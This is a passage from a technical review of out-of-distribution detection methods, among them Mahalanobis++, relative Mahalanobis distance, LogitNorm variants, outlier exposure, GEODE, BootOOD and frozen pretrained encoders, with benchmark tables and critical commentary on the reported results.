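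They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian, and vectors drawn from a Gaussian in many dimensions all have nearly the same length. For example, vectors of 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1 have lengths of about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The lengths in SwinV2-B varied far more than its fitted Gaussians predicted, both between classes and within them, while those in the ViT varied about as much as predicted.

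Suppose the features of leaves with scab centre on (2, 0) and those of leaves with rust on (0, 10), with equal variance in both directions. A flower at (1, 1) is 1.4 units from the scab mean. A badly rusted leaf at (0, 14) lies in the same direction from the origin as the rust mean but is 4 units away from it. A score based on distance to the nearest class mean therefore ranks the flower as more in-distribution than the leaf.

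In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors tended to look ID and inputs with long ones tended to look OOD, regardless of which they were. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the feature vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the method often fails on black or other single-colour images, which produce weak activations and therefore short feature vectors.

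Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and the covariance matrix. In the example, the rusted leaf moves to (0, 1), where the other rusted leaves now are, and the flower moves to (0.71, 0.71), about 0.77 from either class. In SwinV2-B, a measure of how far each class's variances deviate from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12, while in the ViT it stayed at 0.05. Müller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models.

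Scaling cannot add separation, so any improvement must come from separation already there. It can remove separation, for example by making an ID input at (10, 0) and an OOD input at (1, 0) identical.

### Choosing how much of the length to remove

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, turn this all-or-nothing choice into a continuous one. They rescale each feature vector by a power of its own length:

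$$\phi_\beta(h) = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert^{\beta}}, \qquad \lVert \phi_\beta(h)\rVert = \lVert h\rVert^{1-\beta}$$

Each feature vector keeps its direction. Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The table shows the effect on two vectors of lengths 4 and 16.

| β | New lengths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 and 64 | Exaggerates the difference in length |
| 0 | 4 and 16 | None |
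| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | Reduces the difference |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Removes it |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | Reverses it |

The best β differed widely between networks and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without OOD examples, Janiak and colleagues take two measurements of the ID features at a range of β values from −2 to 2.

The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality *m*, which measures in how many directions the data extend around a typical point. If doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, the data are locally two-dimensional, and if it multiplies them by eight, they are three-dimensional. The second is the slope *s* of the within-class variances. One sorts the eigenvalues of the within-class covariance matrix from largest to smallest and fits a straight line to their logarithms. Eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give a slope of −0.69. The rule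 uses the product

$$P(\beta) = m(\beta)\,\lvert s(\beta)\rvert$$

As β increases, this product usually rises to a peak and then falls, though for some networks it dips instead. The rule sets β to its value at the peak or the dip.

The justification for this rule is mostly empirical. When Janiak and colleagues compared different networks, a lower product was associated with better detection, but within a single network the rule usually picks the β with the highest product. They point out that a pattern across networks may not hold within one.

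They tested the rule on 12 transformers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table gives FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance, averaged over five OOD sets. The four networks listed were pretrained on larger datasets.

| Network | Original features (β = 0) | Length one (β = 1) | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 35.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ViT-L | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| EVA02 | 40.8% | 38.2% | 39.5% |
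| CLIP | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Average of all 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The average gain over Mahalanobis++ is only 0.7 points, and the rule beat both fixed settings on 7 of the 12 networks. The rule's main advantage is avoiding the loss of about 3 points that scaling to length one caused on the two ViTs. That loss is an exception to Müller and Hein's claim that scaling helps consistently.

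### Subtracting a background distance

The Mahalanobis distance can also fail because it adds up deviations along too many directions that don't help separate ID from OOD inputs. If the two differ in only one direction out of hundreds, random variation in the others can hide the difference.

Suppose OOD inputs lie 5 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction, which adds about 25 to their squared distance. Another 400 directions, in which ID and OOD inputs have the same distribution, add about 400 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 28. The squared distance then gives an AUROC of only about 73%, although the one useful direction alone would give over 99.9%.

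Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that background:

$$\text{RMD}_c(h) = \text{MD}_c(h) - \text{MD}_0(h)$$

MD<sub>c</sub> is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class *c*, and MD<sub>0</sub> is the squared distance to the overall mean under the overall covariance matrix. RMD<sub>c</sub> is MD<sub>c</sub> − MD<sub>0</sub>, and the score is the negative of the smallest RMD<sub>c</sub>. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the class and overall Gaussians match, so their terms cancel. In a direction that separates the classes, the overall variance is much larger than the variance within a class, so the subtraction removes little. In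 a simulation by Ren and colleagues with one useful direction, replacing MD with RMD raised AUROC from 83.13% to 100%.

This is a kind of recentring, but the amount subtracted depends on each input's features. When ElAraby and colleagues normalised distances with constants for each task, AUROC fell slightly, because constants cannot cancel noise that varies between inputs.

Ren and colleagues tested the method on images, on genetic sequences and on CLINC, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. The table gives AUROC.

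| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% |
| Small convolutional network, trained from scratch | Genetic sequences | 53.10% | 68.98% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC requests | 75.48% | 91.98% |
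| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC requests | 97.92% | 97.62% |

The relative distance helped most with pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, which leaves little for the subtraction to cancel. How much fine-tuning seems to improve the features also depends on the distance used. For the ViT, fine-tuning raised AUROC by 27 points with the ordinary distance but by 13 with the relative one.

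On the genetic sequences, the AUROC of the ordinary distance rose to 66.19% after 50,000 training steps, then fell to 53.10% by step 500,000. Over the same run, the AUROC of the relative distance rose along with classification accuracy and then levelled off. The separation was therefore still in the features, but someone who tracked only the ordinary distance might have concluded that training had destroyed it.

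### Different scores from the same image features

Scores computed from a classifier's outputs can differ just as much. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions. To classify an image, it computes the cosine similarity between the image's features and the text features of each class name. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapted CLIP to Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects, with 16 images per class. They compared three scores computed from the same similarities. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over four OOD sets.

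| Image network | Softmax at the default temperature | Largest similarity | Softmax at a tuned temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.67% | 12.65% | 14.67% |
| ResNet-101 | 27.11% | 26.93% | 8.54% |
| ViT-B/32 | 26.40% | 17.13% | 6.17% |

On ViT-B/32, changing only the temperature cut FPR@95 by 20 points. CLIP's default setting multiplies the similarities by 100 before the softmax, so an ID image that resembles two classes almost equally can rank below an OOD image that slightly favours one. A higher temperature can reverse that order, but it needs tuning for each dataset. On ResNet-50, the largest similarity was the better score.

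CLIP's image features did not change in this adaptation. CoOp freezes both the image and text networks and learns only the words around each class name in the text input. In the main experiment with ViT-B/16, it cut FPR@95 from 37.96% to 8.35% with the largest similarity as the score. The image features must already have held the separation, and better class vectors made it show up in the score. With a tuned softmax, FPR@95 fell only from 15.28% to 6.41%, because that score already captured much of the separation before the adaptation.

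### Reading earlier layers

Some separation may be missing from the final features but still present earlier in the network. Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage *l* they average the activations over the image, scale the result to length one, and compute a prototype *p<sub>l,c</sub>* for each class from a small set of ID images. With *h̃<sub>l</sub>* as an input's scaled activations at that stage, the score is the average similarity to the best-matching prototype:

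$$S_{\text{fusion}}(x) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{l}\max_c\; \tilde h_l^{\top} p_{l,c}$$

The table compares AUROC on ResNet-18 with that of NNGuide, a detector that uses similarity to the nearest training features in the last layer.

| ID data | OOD data | NNGuide | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.59% | 98.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.55% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 76.51% | 95.52% |
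| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.82% | 74.47% |

Earlier layers helped a lot with house numbers, which look different from the training images, but not with other small photographs of objects. Ray found the same pattern when he removed the early layer from his CenterLoss system. AUROC fell from 91.63% to 89.88% on house numbers but hardly changed on CIFAR-100 images. He used one random seed for this comparison, and AUROC on house numbers varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

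The ImageNet results from Gul and colleagues are harder to trust. They report an AUROC of 50.30% for the energy score on ResNet-50, while Djurisic and colleagues obtained 86.17% using the same architecture and four OOD sets with the same names. The reported improvements over such weak baselines therefore mean little.

A single earlier layer is rarely a good substitute for the last one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested layers one at a time in several vision-language models and found marginal and inconsistent gains at best. The difference between ID and OOD inputs is at least as large in earlier layers as in the last, but it is often harder for a simple score to use.

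Averaging one score per layer can also miss differences that appear only when layers are considered together. Suppose one number from an early layer and one from a late layer are both 1 or both −1 for ID inputs, but always have opposite signs for OOD inputs. Each number looks normal on its own, so adding two separate scores gives an AUROC of 50%, while the product of the two numbers separates the groups completely. *MM++* (2026) therefore models scaled features from several layers jointly, and *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) fits one low-dimensional subspace to shallow and deep layers together.

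### Which detectors suit which geometry

It would help to know in advance which score to use on a given network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They used four ID datasets, three training methods for VGG-13 and five random seeds. They sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. For each setting, they used rank tests to find the scores statistically tied with the best.

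On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were most often in the top group for near-OOD images. For middle and far sets, detectors that use the position of the features did better, especially CTM and fDBD. CTM compares an input's direction with those of the class means, and fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. On the transformer, the top detectors for these sets were mostly ones that measure how badly a subspace fitted to ID features reconstructs an input.

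The two networks also differed in neural collapse. The mismatch between class means and final-layer weights, where 0 is full alignment, was 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. Across configurations, networks with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then trained a model to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network from eight collapse measurements, without any OOD data from that network. They fitted the model on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18. For each ResNet-18 network, they measured how far the best detector on the shortlist fell behind the best of all 22. Compared with always using CTM, the shortlist reduced this shortfall by 55% on near-OOD sets, 75% on middle sets and 80% on far sets.

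That comparison favours the shortlist, because it contained about eight detectors and only the best one's result counted. A random shortlist of the same size is a fairer baseline, and the reductions relative to it were about 36%, 36% and 65%. A user would still have to choose among the eight. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, the predicted shortlist did about as well as a random one.

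The same study found that projecting VGG-13's features onto their main directions of variation before scoring improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. The projection discards the other directions, so it removes information, as scaling to length one does. The detector must therefore have been making poor use of the original features.

### Testing which fault a detector has

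A low AUROC can come from score drift, unread separation or lost separation. Someone with OOD examples can try to tell these apart by measuring the score's AUROC among inputs that the network assigns to the same class or task, and the AUROC of a classifier trained on the frozen features to distinguish ID from OOD.

| AUROC within predicted classes | Classifier on frozen features | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
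| High | High | Score drift between classes |
| Low | High | Unread separation |
| Low | Low | Lost separation, or a classifier that is too weak |

The first measurement has to group the OOD inputs as well as the ID inputs. Comparing each task's ID images with all the OOD images doesn't isolate drift, since for tasks of equal size the average of those AUROCs is simply the overall AUROC. If *q* is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which both inputs get the same predicted class, then

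$$\text{AUROC} = q\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{different}}$$

where *A*<sub>same</sub> and *A*<sub>different</sub> are the AUROCs for pairs with the same and with different predicted classes. Shifting or stretching each class's final scores leaves *A*<sub>same</sub> alone and can change only *A*<sub>different</sub>.

With many classes, this limit is loose. If ten classes are equally common among ID and OOD inputs, only 10% of pairs share a class. Even if *A*<sub>same</sub> is 60%, the formula allows an overall AUROC of up to 96%.

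Shifting scores by predicted class can also improve AUROC on one OOD set merely because of the classes the network assigns to it. Suppose a network labels every house number as a ship, and among inputs labelled as ships, the score separates house numbers from ID images no better than chance. Lowering all ship scores far enough puts the house numbers below every ID image of the other nine classes, which raises AUROC to 95%. But FPR@95 is still 50%, and the shift does not help detect OOD inputs that the network labels as cats.

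A third check, which needs no training, is to compare how far held-out ID inputs and OOD inputs are from their nearest training features. The ID inputs must be held out because training features are often more tightly clustered than features of new images. The separation is intact if the two distributions of distances barely overlap, but even if they overlap heavily, another distance may still separate the inputs. Using the same final features of one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ray obtained an AUROC of 60.66% on house numbers with the Mahalanobis distance and 85.03% with the cosine distance to nearby training images.

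A classifier trained on labelled OOD examples comes closest to measuring how much separation can be recovered from the features, but it needs enough data. With 512 features, a linear classifier can almost always separate 500 images perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its AUROC on new images is informative. A linear classifier can also miss separation that requires a curved boundary. And a classifier may succeed by detecting differences in resizing or compression between two image collections, which would not help it detect the same unfamiliar objects photographed by the user's own camera.

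The calibration head in Ray's CenterLoss system is a classifier of this type, a small additional network trained with house numbers and random noise as OOD examples. But its only inputs are the Mahalanobis distance, the highest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Its AUROC therefore shows how much separation can be recovered from these three numbers, and the full features may hold much more.

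Ray also trained a version of the head with noise as the only OOD data. He writes that AUROC on house numbers then fell from 91.63% to 89.14%, but in his results 89.14% is the figure for CIFAR-100 images. The figure for house numbers is 92.22%, slightly above the original 91.63%. The difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the experiment gives no evidence that training on house numbers helped the head detect them. With only three inputs, the head may have had little more to learn from real OOD images.

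The main weakness of all these tests is that a result for one OOD set may not hold for another. A classifier trained on house numbers may rely entirely on a feature that responds to digits, in which case its success is no evidence that the features separate unfamiliar animals from ID inputs. One can train the classifier on several OOD sets and test it on another. If it succeeds, the difference it learned carries over to at least one new kind of input. If it fails, the features may have lost the separation for that set, or the set may differ from ID inputs in a direction that the classifier could not learn from the training sets. Training a second classifier on part of the left-out set can distinguish these cases. But even if the second classifier has a high AUROC, a detector fitted only to ID data may not be able to find the same difference, as Balachandran's test with posts about Mac hardware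 showed.

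## Changing the representation by training

If even a flexible classifier trained on plenty of labelled OOD examples cannot separate the features, the layers that compute them have to change so that they map leaves and flowers to different vectors again. Retraining only the final layer cannot help, because it receives the same overlapping features.

A network can fit its class labels without learning features that separate ID from OOD inputs, and nobody knows in advance which OOD inputs will arrive. The missing information has to come from another network, from examples that stand in for OOD inputs, or from pretraining on more varied data. All three take more work than shifting a score, and changing the weights can also change how well the network classifies ID inputs.

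### Learning from a teacher network

Yang and colleagues propose teacher-guided training as a remedy for domain-sensitivity collapse. It uses a frozen copy of DINOv2 as a teacher, which computes a feature vector *u* for each training image. The labels already train the student network to separate the classes, so the method removes that part of the teacher's features. It subtracts the teacher's overall mean μ, then uses a projection *P* to take out the directions in which the teacher's class means differ:

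$$u_{\text{res}} = (I-P)(u-\mu)$$

Suppose the teacher has three features, with means of (2, 0, 5) for scab and (−2, 0, 5) for rust. The overall mean is (0, 0, 5), and the classes differ only along the first feature. For a scabbed leaf with features (3, 1, 5.5), subtracting the overall mean gives (3, 1, 0.5), and the projection then sets the first feature to zero, giving (0, 1, 0.5).

A small additional network *g* then tries to predict this residual from the student's features *h*. The loss for each training image is

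$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\left[1-\cos\big(g(h),\,u_{\text{res}}\big)\right]$$

The penalty in brackets is 0 if the prediction points in the same direction as the residual and 1 if the two are at right angles. The prediction can be good only if *h* keeps information about how images vary within a class, which ordinary training may discard. During training, every image must also pass through the teacher. The teacher and *g* are not needed after training, so the student runs as fast as an ordinary network.

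Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each of their eight single-domain datasets with λ = 1. The table gives average FPR@95, which they define as the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary training | Other domains, with teacher | Unseen classes, ordinary training | Unseen classes, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
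| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |

On images from other domains, FPR@95 fell by 11.61 points for the Mahalanobis distance, 10.78 for ViM and 12.27 for the nearest-neighbour distance. (The paper's abstract gives 12.87 for the last, which doesn't match its table.) Because the distance formulas stayed the same, these gains must have come from the features. Unseen classes from the same domain remained hard to detect.

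The comparison does not show that the residual itself caused the improvement, since other training signals from a stronger network might also help. Classification accuracy rose from 66.5% to 74.2% on Rock, which has only about 1,550 training images, and from 52.9% to 57.8% on Food. It fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on Yoga and changed by less than 0.2 points on four other datasets.

The best λ also depends on the score. On EuroSAT, raising λ from 1 to 1.5 cut FPR@95 on other domains from 28.67% to 14.84% for ReAct but increased it from 10.31% to 23.08% for the energy score. Someone without OOD images could not tell which λ to use.

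The method helped much less when the student was itself a DINOv2 network. With the Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned DINOv2 had an average FPR@95 of 22.30% on other domains, and adding the teacher only reduced this to 21.46%. The frozen teacher had an FPR@95 of 1.09%, so fine-tuning had lost something that the teacher still had. This counts against Yang and colleagues' suggestion that the teacher had little to add because both networks started from the same weights.

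The leaf example suggests another reason. The third feature is about 5 for every leaf, so it may distinguish leaves from other pictures. Subtracting the mean removes this shared value from the target, so a student can match the residual of every training image without keeping that feature.

### Normalising the logits during training

LogitNorm, a 2022 method, changes the classification loss. Ordinary training can lower the loss on a correctly classified image just by making its logits larger. For example, doubling logits of 2 and 1 raises the top probability from 0.73 to 0.88. LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logit vector by the product of its length and a constant τ before the softmax.

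Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that training with LogitNorm concentrates the features in a few directions. They also observed that OOD features lie closer to the origin than ID features even with ordinary training. Since the length of the logits is roughly proportional to the length of the features, LogitNorm in effect scales each input's logits by the distance of its features from the origin. They argue that this encourages features to collapse towards the origin.

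Their replacement, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class *ĉ* and each other class:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{i\neq \hat c}\frac{z_{\hat c}-z_i}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_i\rVert}$$

In the earlier example of three evenly spaced classes with weight vectors of length one, an input on the first class mean, at (4, 0, 0), has logits of 4, −2 and −2. An input at (2, 3.46, 0), exactly between the first two classes, has logits of 2, 2 and −4. Both logit vectors have length 4.90, so LogitNorm scales them equally. *D* is 3.46 for the first input and 1.73 for the second.

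When the weight vectors are equally far apart, *D* is proportional to the average gap between the top logit and the others. Dividing the logits by *D* holds the average gap constant, so the loss on a correctly classified image is lowest when all the gaps are equal. ELogitNorm has no constant to tune. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds.

| Score | Near-OOD, ordinary loss | Near-OOD, ELogitNorm | Far-OOD, ordinary loss | Far-OOD, ELogitNorm |
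|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 92.89% | 90.73% | 96.68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 92.56% | 92.96% | 96.60% |
| SCALE | 82.62% | 92.36% | 86.46% | 96.94% |

The nearest-neighbour gains are the clearest evidence of better features, because that score does not use the logits. They are much smaller than the gains for SCALE, so part of SCALE's improvement probably comes from making existing separation easier to detect.

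Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ELogitNorm for 30 epochs on ImageNet-1K and used the maximum softmax probability as the OOD score. AUROC rose from 85.23% to 93.19% on far-OOD images, but only from 76.02% to 76.88% on near-OOD images. On SSB-Hard, one of the two near-OOD sets, it fell from 72.09% to 70.52%. They report that ELogitNorm maintains classification accuracy, whereas LogitNorm reduces it.

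Tests in *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) support the criticism of LogitNorm. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised the near-OOD AUROC of the energy score from 87.58% to 91.04% but lowered that of the nearest-neighbour score from 90.64% to 89.68%. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the energy score's AUROC was only 29.67% with LogitNorm.

### Training with collected outliers

Outlier exposure, introduced in 2019, adds images from outside the ID classes to the training set and trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on them. In Abrahao's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 88.03% to 94.91%, but the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 90.64% to 88.93%.

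To find out which outliers matter, Abrahao grouped them by the cosine similarity between their features and the nearest class mean, then trained a separate network with each group.

| Outliers used | Number | Near-OOD AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.03% | 95.22% |
| Similarity 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,289 | 88.82% | 87.93% |
| Similarity 0.7 to 0.85 | 15,526 | 93.99% | 93.68% |
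| Similarity above 0.85 | 13,035 | 94.45% | 94.41% |
| All | 29,850 | 94.14% | 94.24% |

Abrahao concludes that outlier exposure works by adjusting the boundary around the ID classes and that the most similar outliers produce nearly all of the gain. But the middle group did almost as well as the most similar one, and the least similar group may have done poorly because it was by far the smallest, as Abrahao acknowledges. The table does show that half the outliers are enough and that outlier exposure lowers classification accuracy by about a point.

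The benefit of outlier exposure depends heavily on how closely the training outliers match the OOD test images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and outliers from ImageNet, it had an AUROC of 99.92% on Tiny ImageNet but only 77.38% on CIFAR-10. Tiny ImageNet also comes from ImageNet, though its classes do not overlap with those of the outliers. Replacing the outliers with photographs of places lowered the two results to 95.20% and 75.05%. Abrahao estimates that the match with Tiny ImageNet inflated the published near-OOD average by about 11 points.

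Training with outliers can also make one score much better and another worse than chance. A 2025 method called PFS pushes the features of outliers into directions that the final layer ignores. With PFS on CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax probability had a near-OOD AUROC of 93.75%, but the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 14.38%.

The second result means that the nearest-neighbour distance still separated most pairs, but in the wrong order. Abrahao attributes the failure to geometry and proves that if OOD features are at right angles to all ID features, their distance to an ID input does not depend on that input's class. This cannot be the whole explanation, because such features would also be far from every ID input, so a nearest-neighbour detector should find them easily.

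### Making outliers from ID features

GEODE and BootOOD avoid collecting outliers by constructing artificial features during training. GEODE, Abrahao's method, shuffles each feature separately across a batch of images, so one artificial vector might take its first number from a cat, its second from a truck and its third from a bird. It then trains the network to make these vectors short. If *s* is the vector's highest cosine similarity to any class mean and *r* is the typical length of ID features, the target length is

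$$t = \alpha s^2 r$$

and the loss adds the squared difference between the vector's length and *t*. The default α is 0.2. With *r* = 10, an artificial vector with a similarity of 0.9 has a target length of 1.62, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has a target of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, a second term penalises ID features that are shorter than *r*.

Abrahao presents the varying target as the central idea because it should preserve the distances that a nearest-neighbour detector uses. But in an ordinary network, the shuffled features had an average similarity of only 0.096, which puts the target close to zero. The target also never exceeds a fifth of the ID length, while real near-OOD features were about 84% as long as ID features, measured from the overall mean. The artificial features therefore do not closely imitate real near-OOD inputs.

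| ID data | Score | Ordinary training | GEODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum softmax probability | 88.03% | 90.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 87.58% | 92.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 89.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum softmax probability | 81.69% | 81.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 82.03% | 82.25% |
| ImageNet-200 | Maximum softmax probability | 83.34% | 82.28% |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 82.50% | 81.56% |

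The near-OOD AUROCs in the table improved clearly only on CIFAR-10, and only for scores that use the logits. The CIFAR-100 gains were no larger than the variation between seeds. Both CIFAR-100 networks trained for 400 epochs, four times the usual number. The extra epochs alone raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 80.25% to 81.69%, far more than GEODE added. On ImageNet-200, GEODE did slightly worse on these scores despite training for 200 epochs instead of 90. On CIFAR-10, combining GEODE with outlier exposure raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 94.79%, but outlier exposure again requires collected outliers.

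*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) first trains the classifier until it approaches neural collapse, then mixes the features of two images from different classes instead of shuffling them. Near neural collapse, a point between two class means is closer to the overall centre than either mean. If each of ten class means is at distance 1 from the centre, the point halfway between any two is at distance 0.67.

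During a second phase of training, an extra output layer learns to sort the mixed features into four shells closer to the centre than the ID features. The loss also pulls each mixed feature towards the radius of its shell and away from the weight vectors of the known classes. But the published algorithm scales the mixed features to length one before applying these losses, so the losses can change only the features' direction. The extra layer is discarded after training.

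The near-OOD AUROC of a BootOOD network depends strongly on the score.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 92.40% | 43.09% | 74.75% |
| Entropy of the probabilities | 88.32% | 83.09% | 82.95% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.17% | 82.31% | 84.16% |
| Energy | 87.65% | 81.98% | 80.79% |

The main comparison in the BootOOD paper uses the best score in each column. Wang and colleagues say they chose the score using only ID validation images, but those images cannot show which score best separates ID from OOD images. When every result uses maximum softmax probability, BootOOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 is only about one point higher than Abrahao's results for ordinary training.

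The result for feature length on CIFAR-100 is also hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. An AUROC of 43.09% means that OOD images tended to have slightly longer features than ID images, yet the paper describes OOD features as shorter, with only a narrow overlap. Classification accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 95.22% to 95.08%, and rose on CIFAR-100, from 77.19% to 78.89%.

### Using a large encoder without fine-tuning

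Another option is to use features from a large pretrained network without changing its weights. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested this with three sizes of DINOv3. It fitted a single Gaussian to the features of unlabelled ID images and scored new images by their Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The table gives AUROC.

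| ID and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet-200 and SSB-Hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet-200 and NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% |

Larger encoders were much better on near-OOD images but slightly worse on house numbers. On ImageNet-200, the average near-OOD AUROC rose from 70.7% to 88.7%. Only the large encoder did better than Abrahao's ordinary ResNet-18, a much smaller network that reached 83.34% with the maximum softmax probability.

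Barkley and colleagues also tried a more complex detector, a small diffusion model trained on the frozen features. On ImageNet-200, it was 9.3 points worse than the Mahalanobis distance with the small encoder, 3.7 points better with the base encoder and 0.5 points worse with the large one. They conclude that the choice of detector matters less when the features are better. The evidence covers only two detectors, so other scores might still differ.

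The results for text were less uniform. On requests to a virtual assistant, AUROC with the Mahalanobis distance was 79.1% for BERT, an older language model, and 90.3% for Qwen3-4B, a newer one with four billion parameters. With film reviews as the ID data, AUROC was slightly higher for BERT (96.5%) than for Qwen3-4B (95.1%).

This approach needs no labels and leaves any existing classifier's accuracy unchanged. The extra computation is small if the encoder is already in use. Even the diffusion detector added 5.4 milliseconds per request to Qwen3-4B on one graphics card. If the deployed classifier is a different network, the encoder has to run in addition to it.

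The main objection is that a broad encoder can miss unseen classes within a narrow domain. The frozen DINOv2 teacher did this, and its average FPR@95 was 81.21%. The table compares, using the Mahalanobis distance, the teacher with DINOv2 after ordinary fine-tuning on four of Yang and colleagues' datasets.

| Dataset | Other domains, frozen | Other domains, fine-tuned | Unseen classes, frozen | Unseen classes, fine-tuned |
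|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.35% | 0.06% | 100.00% | 37.18% |
| EuroSAT | 0.19% | 4.34% | 65.13% | 36.85% |
| Food | 0.67% | 37.32% | 89.31% | 76.49% |
| Rock | 7.20% | 59.78% | 87.09% | 87.51% |

Fine-tuning on Colon greatly improved detection of unseen tissue types and did not harm detection of other domains. On Rock, it made other domains much harder to detect and did not improve detection of unseen rocks. This is the reverse of what one would expect from domain-sensitivity collapse, because in the ResNet-50 experiments the features collapsed on Colon but not on Rock. The small number of rock photographs could be part of the reason.

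The teacher was the small version of DINOv2, and Barkley and colleagues' results suggest that a larger encoder might recognise more unseen classes. But their near-OOD image tests use varied collections such as ImageNet-200, so they do not show whether a larger encoder would help with tissue slides. The requests to a virtual assistant are a closer comparison, because the OOD requests differ from the ID ones mainly in what the user wants. The larger model did help with those requests.

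Someone who can run two networks could use the frozen encoder to detect images from other domains and a fine-tuned classifier's score to detect unseen classes, rejecting an image if either detector flags it. If each detector accepts 95% of ID images, the pair accepts at least 90%.

### Fine-tuning and recalibration in continual learning

ElAraby and colleagues compared TOOD's recalibration with ten epochs of fine-tuning using bi-directional energy regularization (BER). The table gives average AUROC for networks trained with iCaRL.

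| ID data | Energy, unchanged | TOOD | BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.9% | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.1% | 58.9% | 57.7% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with BER gained 7.6 points, while recalibration with TOOD gained only 0.6. The BER results come from a single seed, but 7.6 points is about five times the standard deviation between seeds for the energy score. On CIFAR-100, BER lowered AUROC by 0.4 points, too little to mean much with one seed. Combining BER and TOOD gave no consistent gain. TOOD takes far less compute because it does not update any weights.

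In Miao and colleagues' design, BER leaves the features frozen. If ElAraby and colleagues kept that design, the CIFAR-10 gain came from separation that was already in the features but that the energy score did not capture. In that case, the gain is not evidence that fine-tuning can restore separation lost through manifold crowding.

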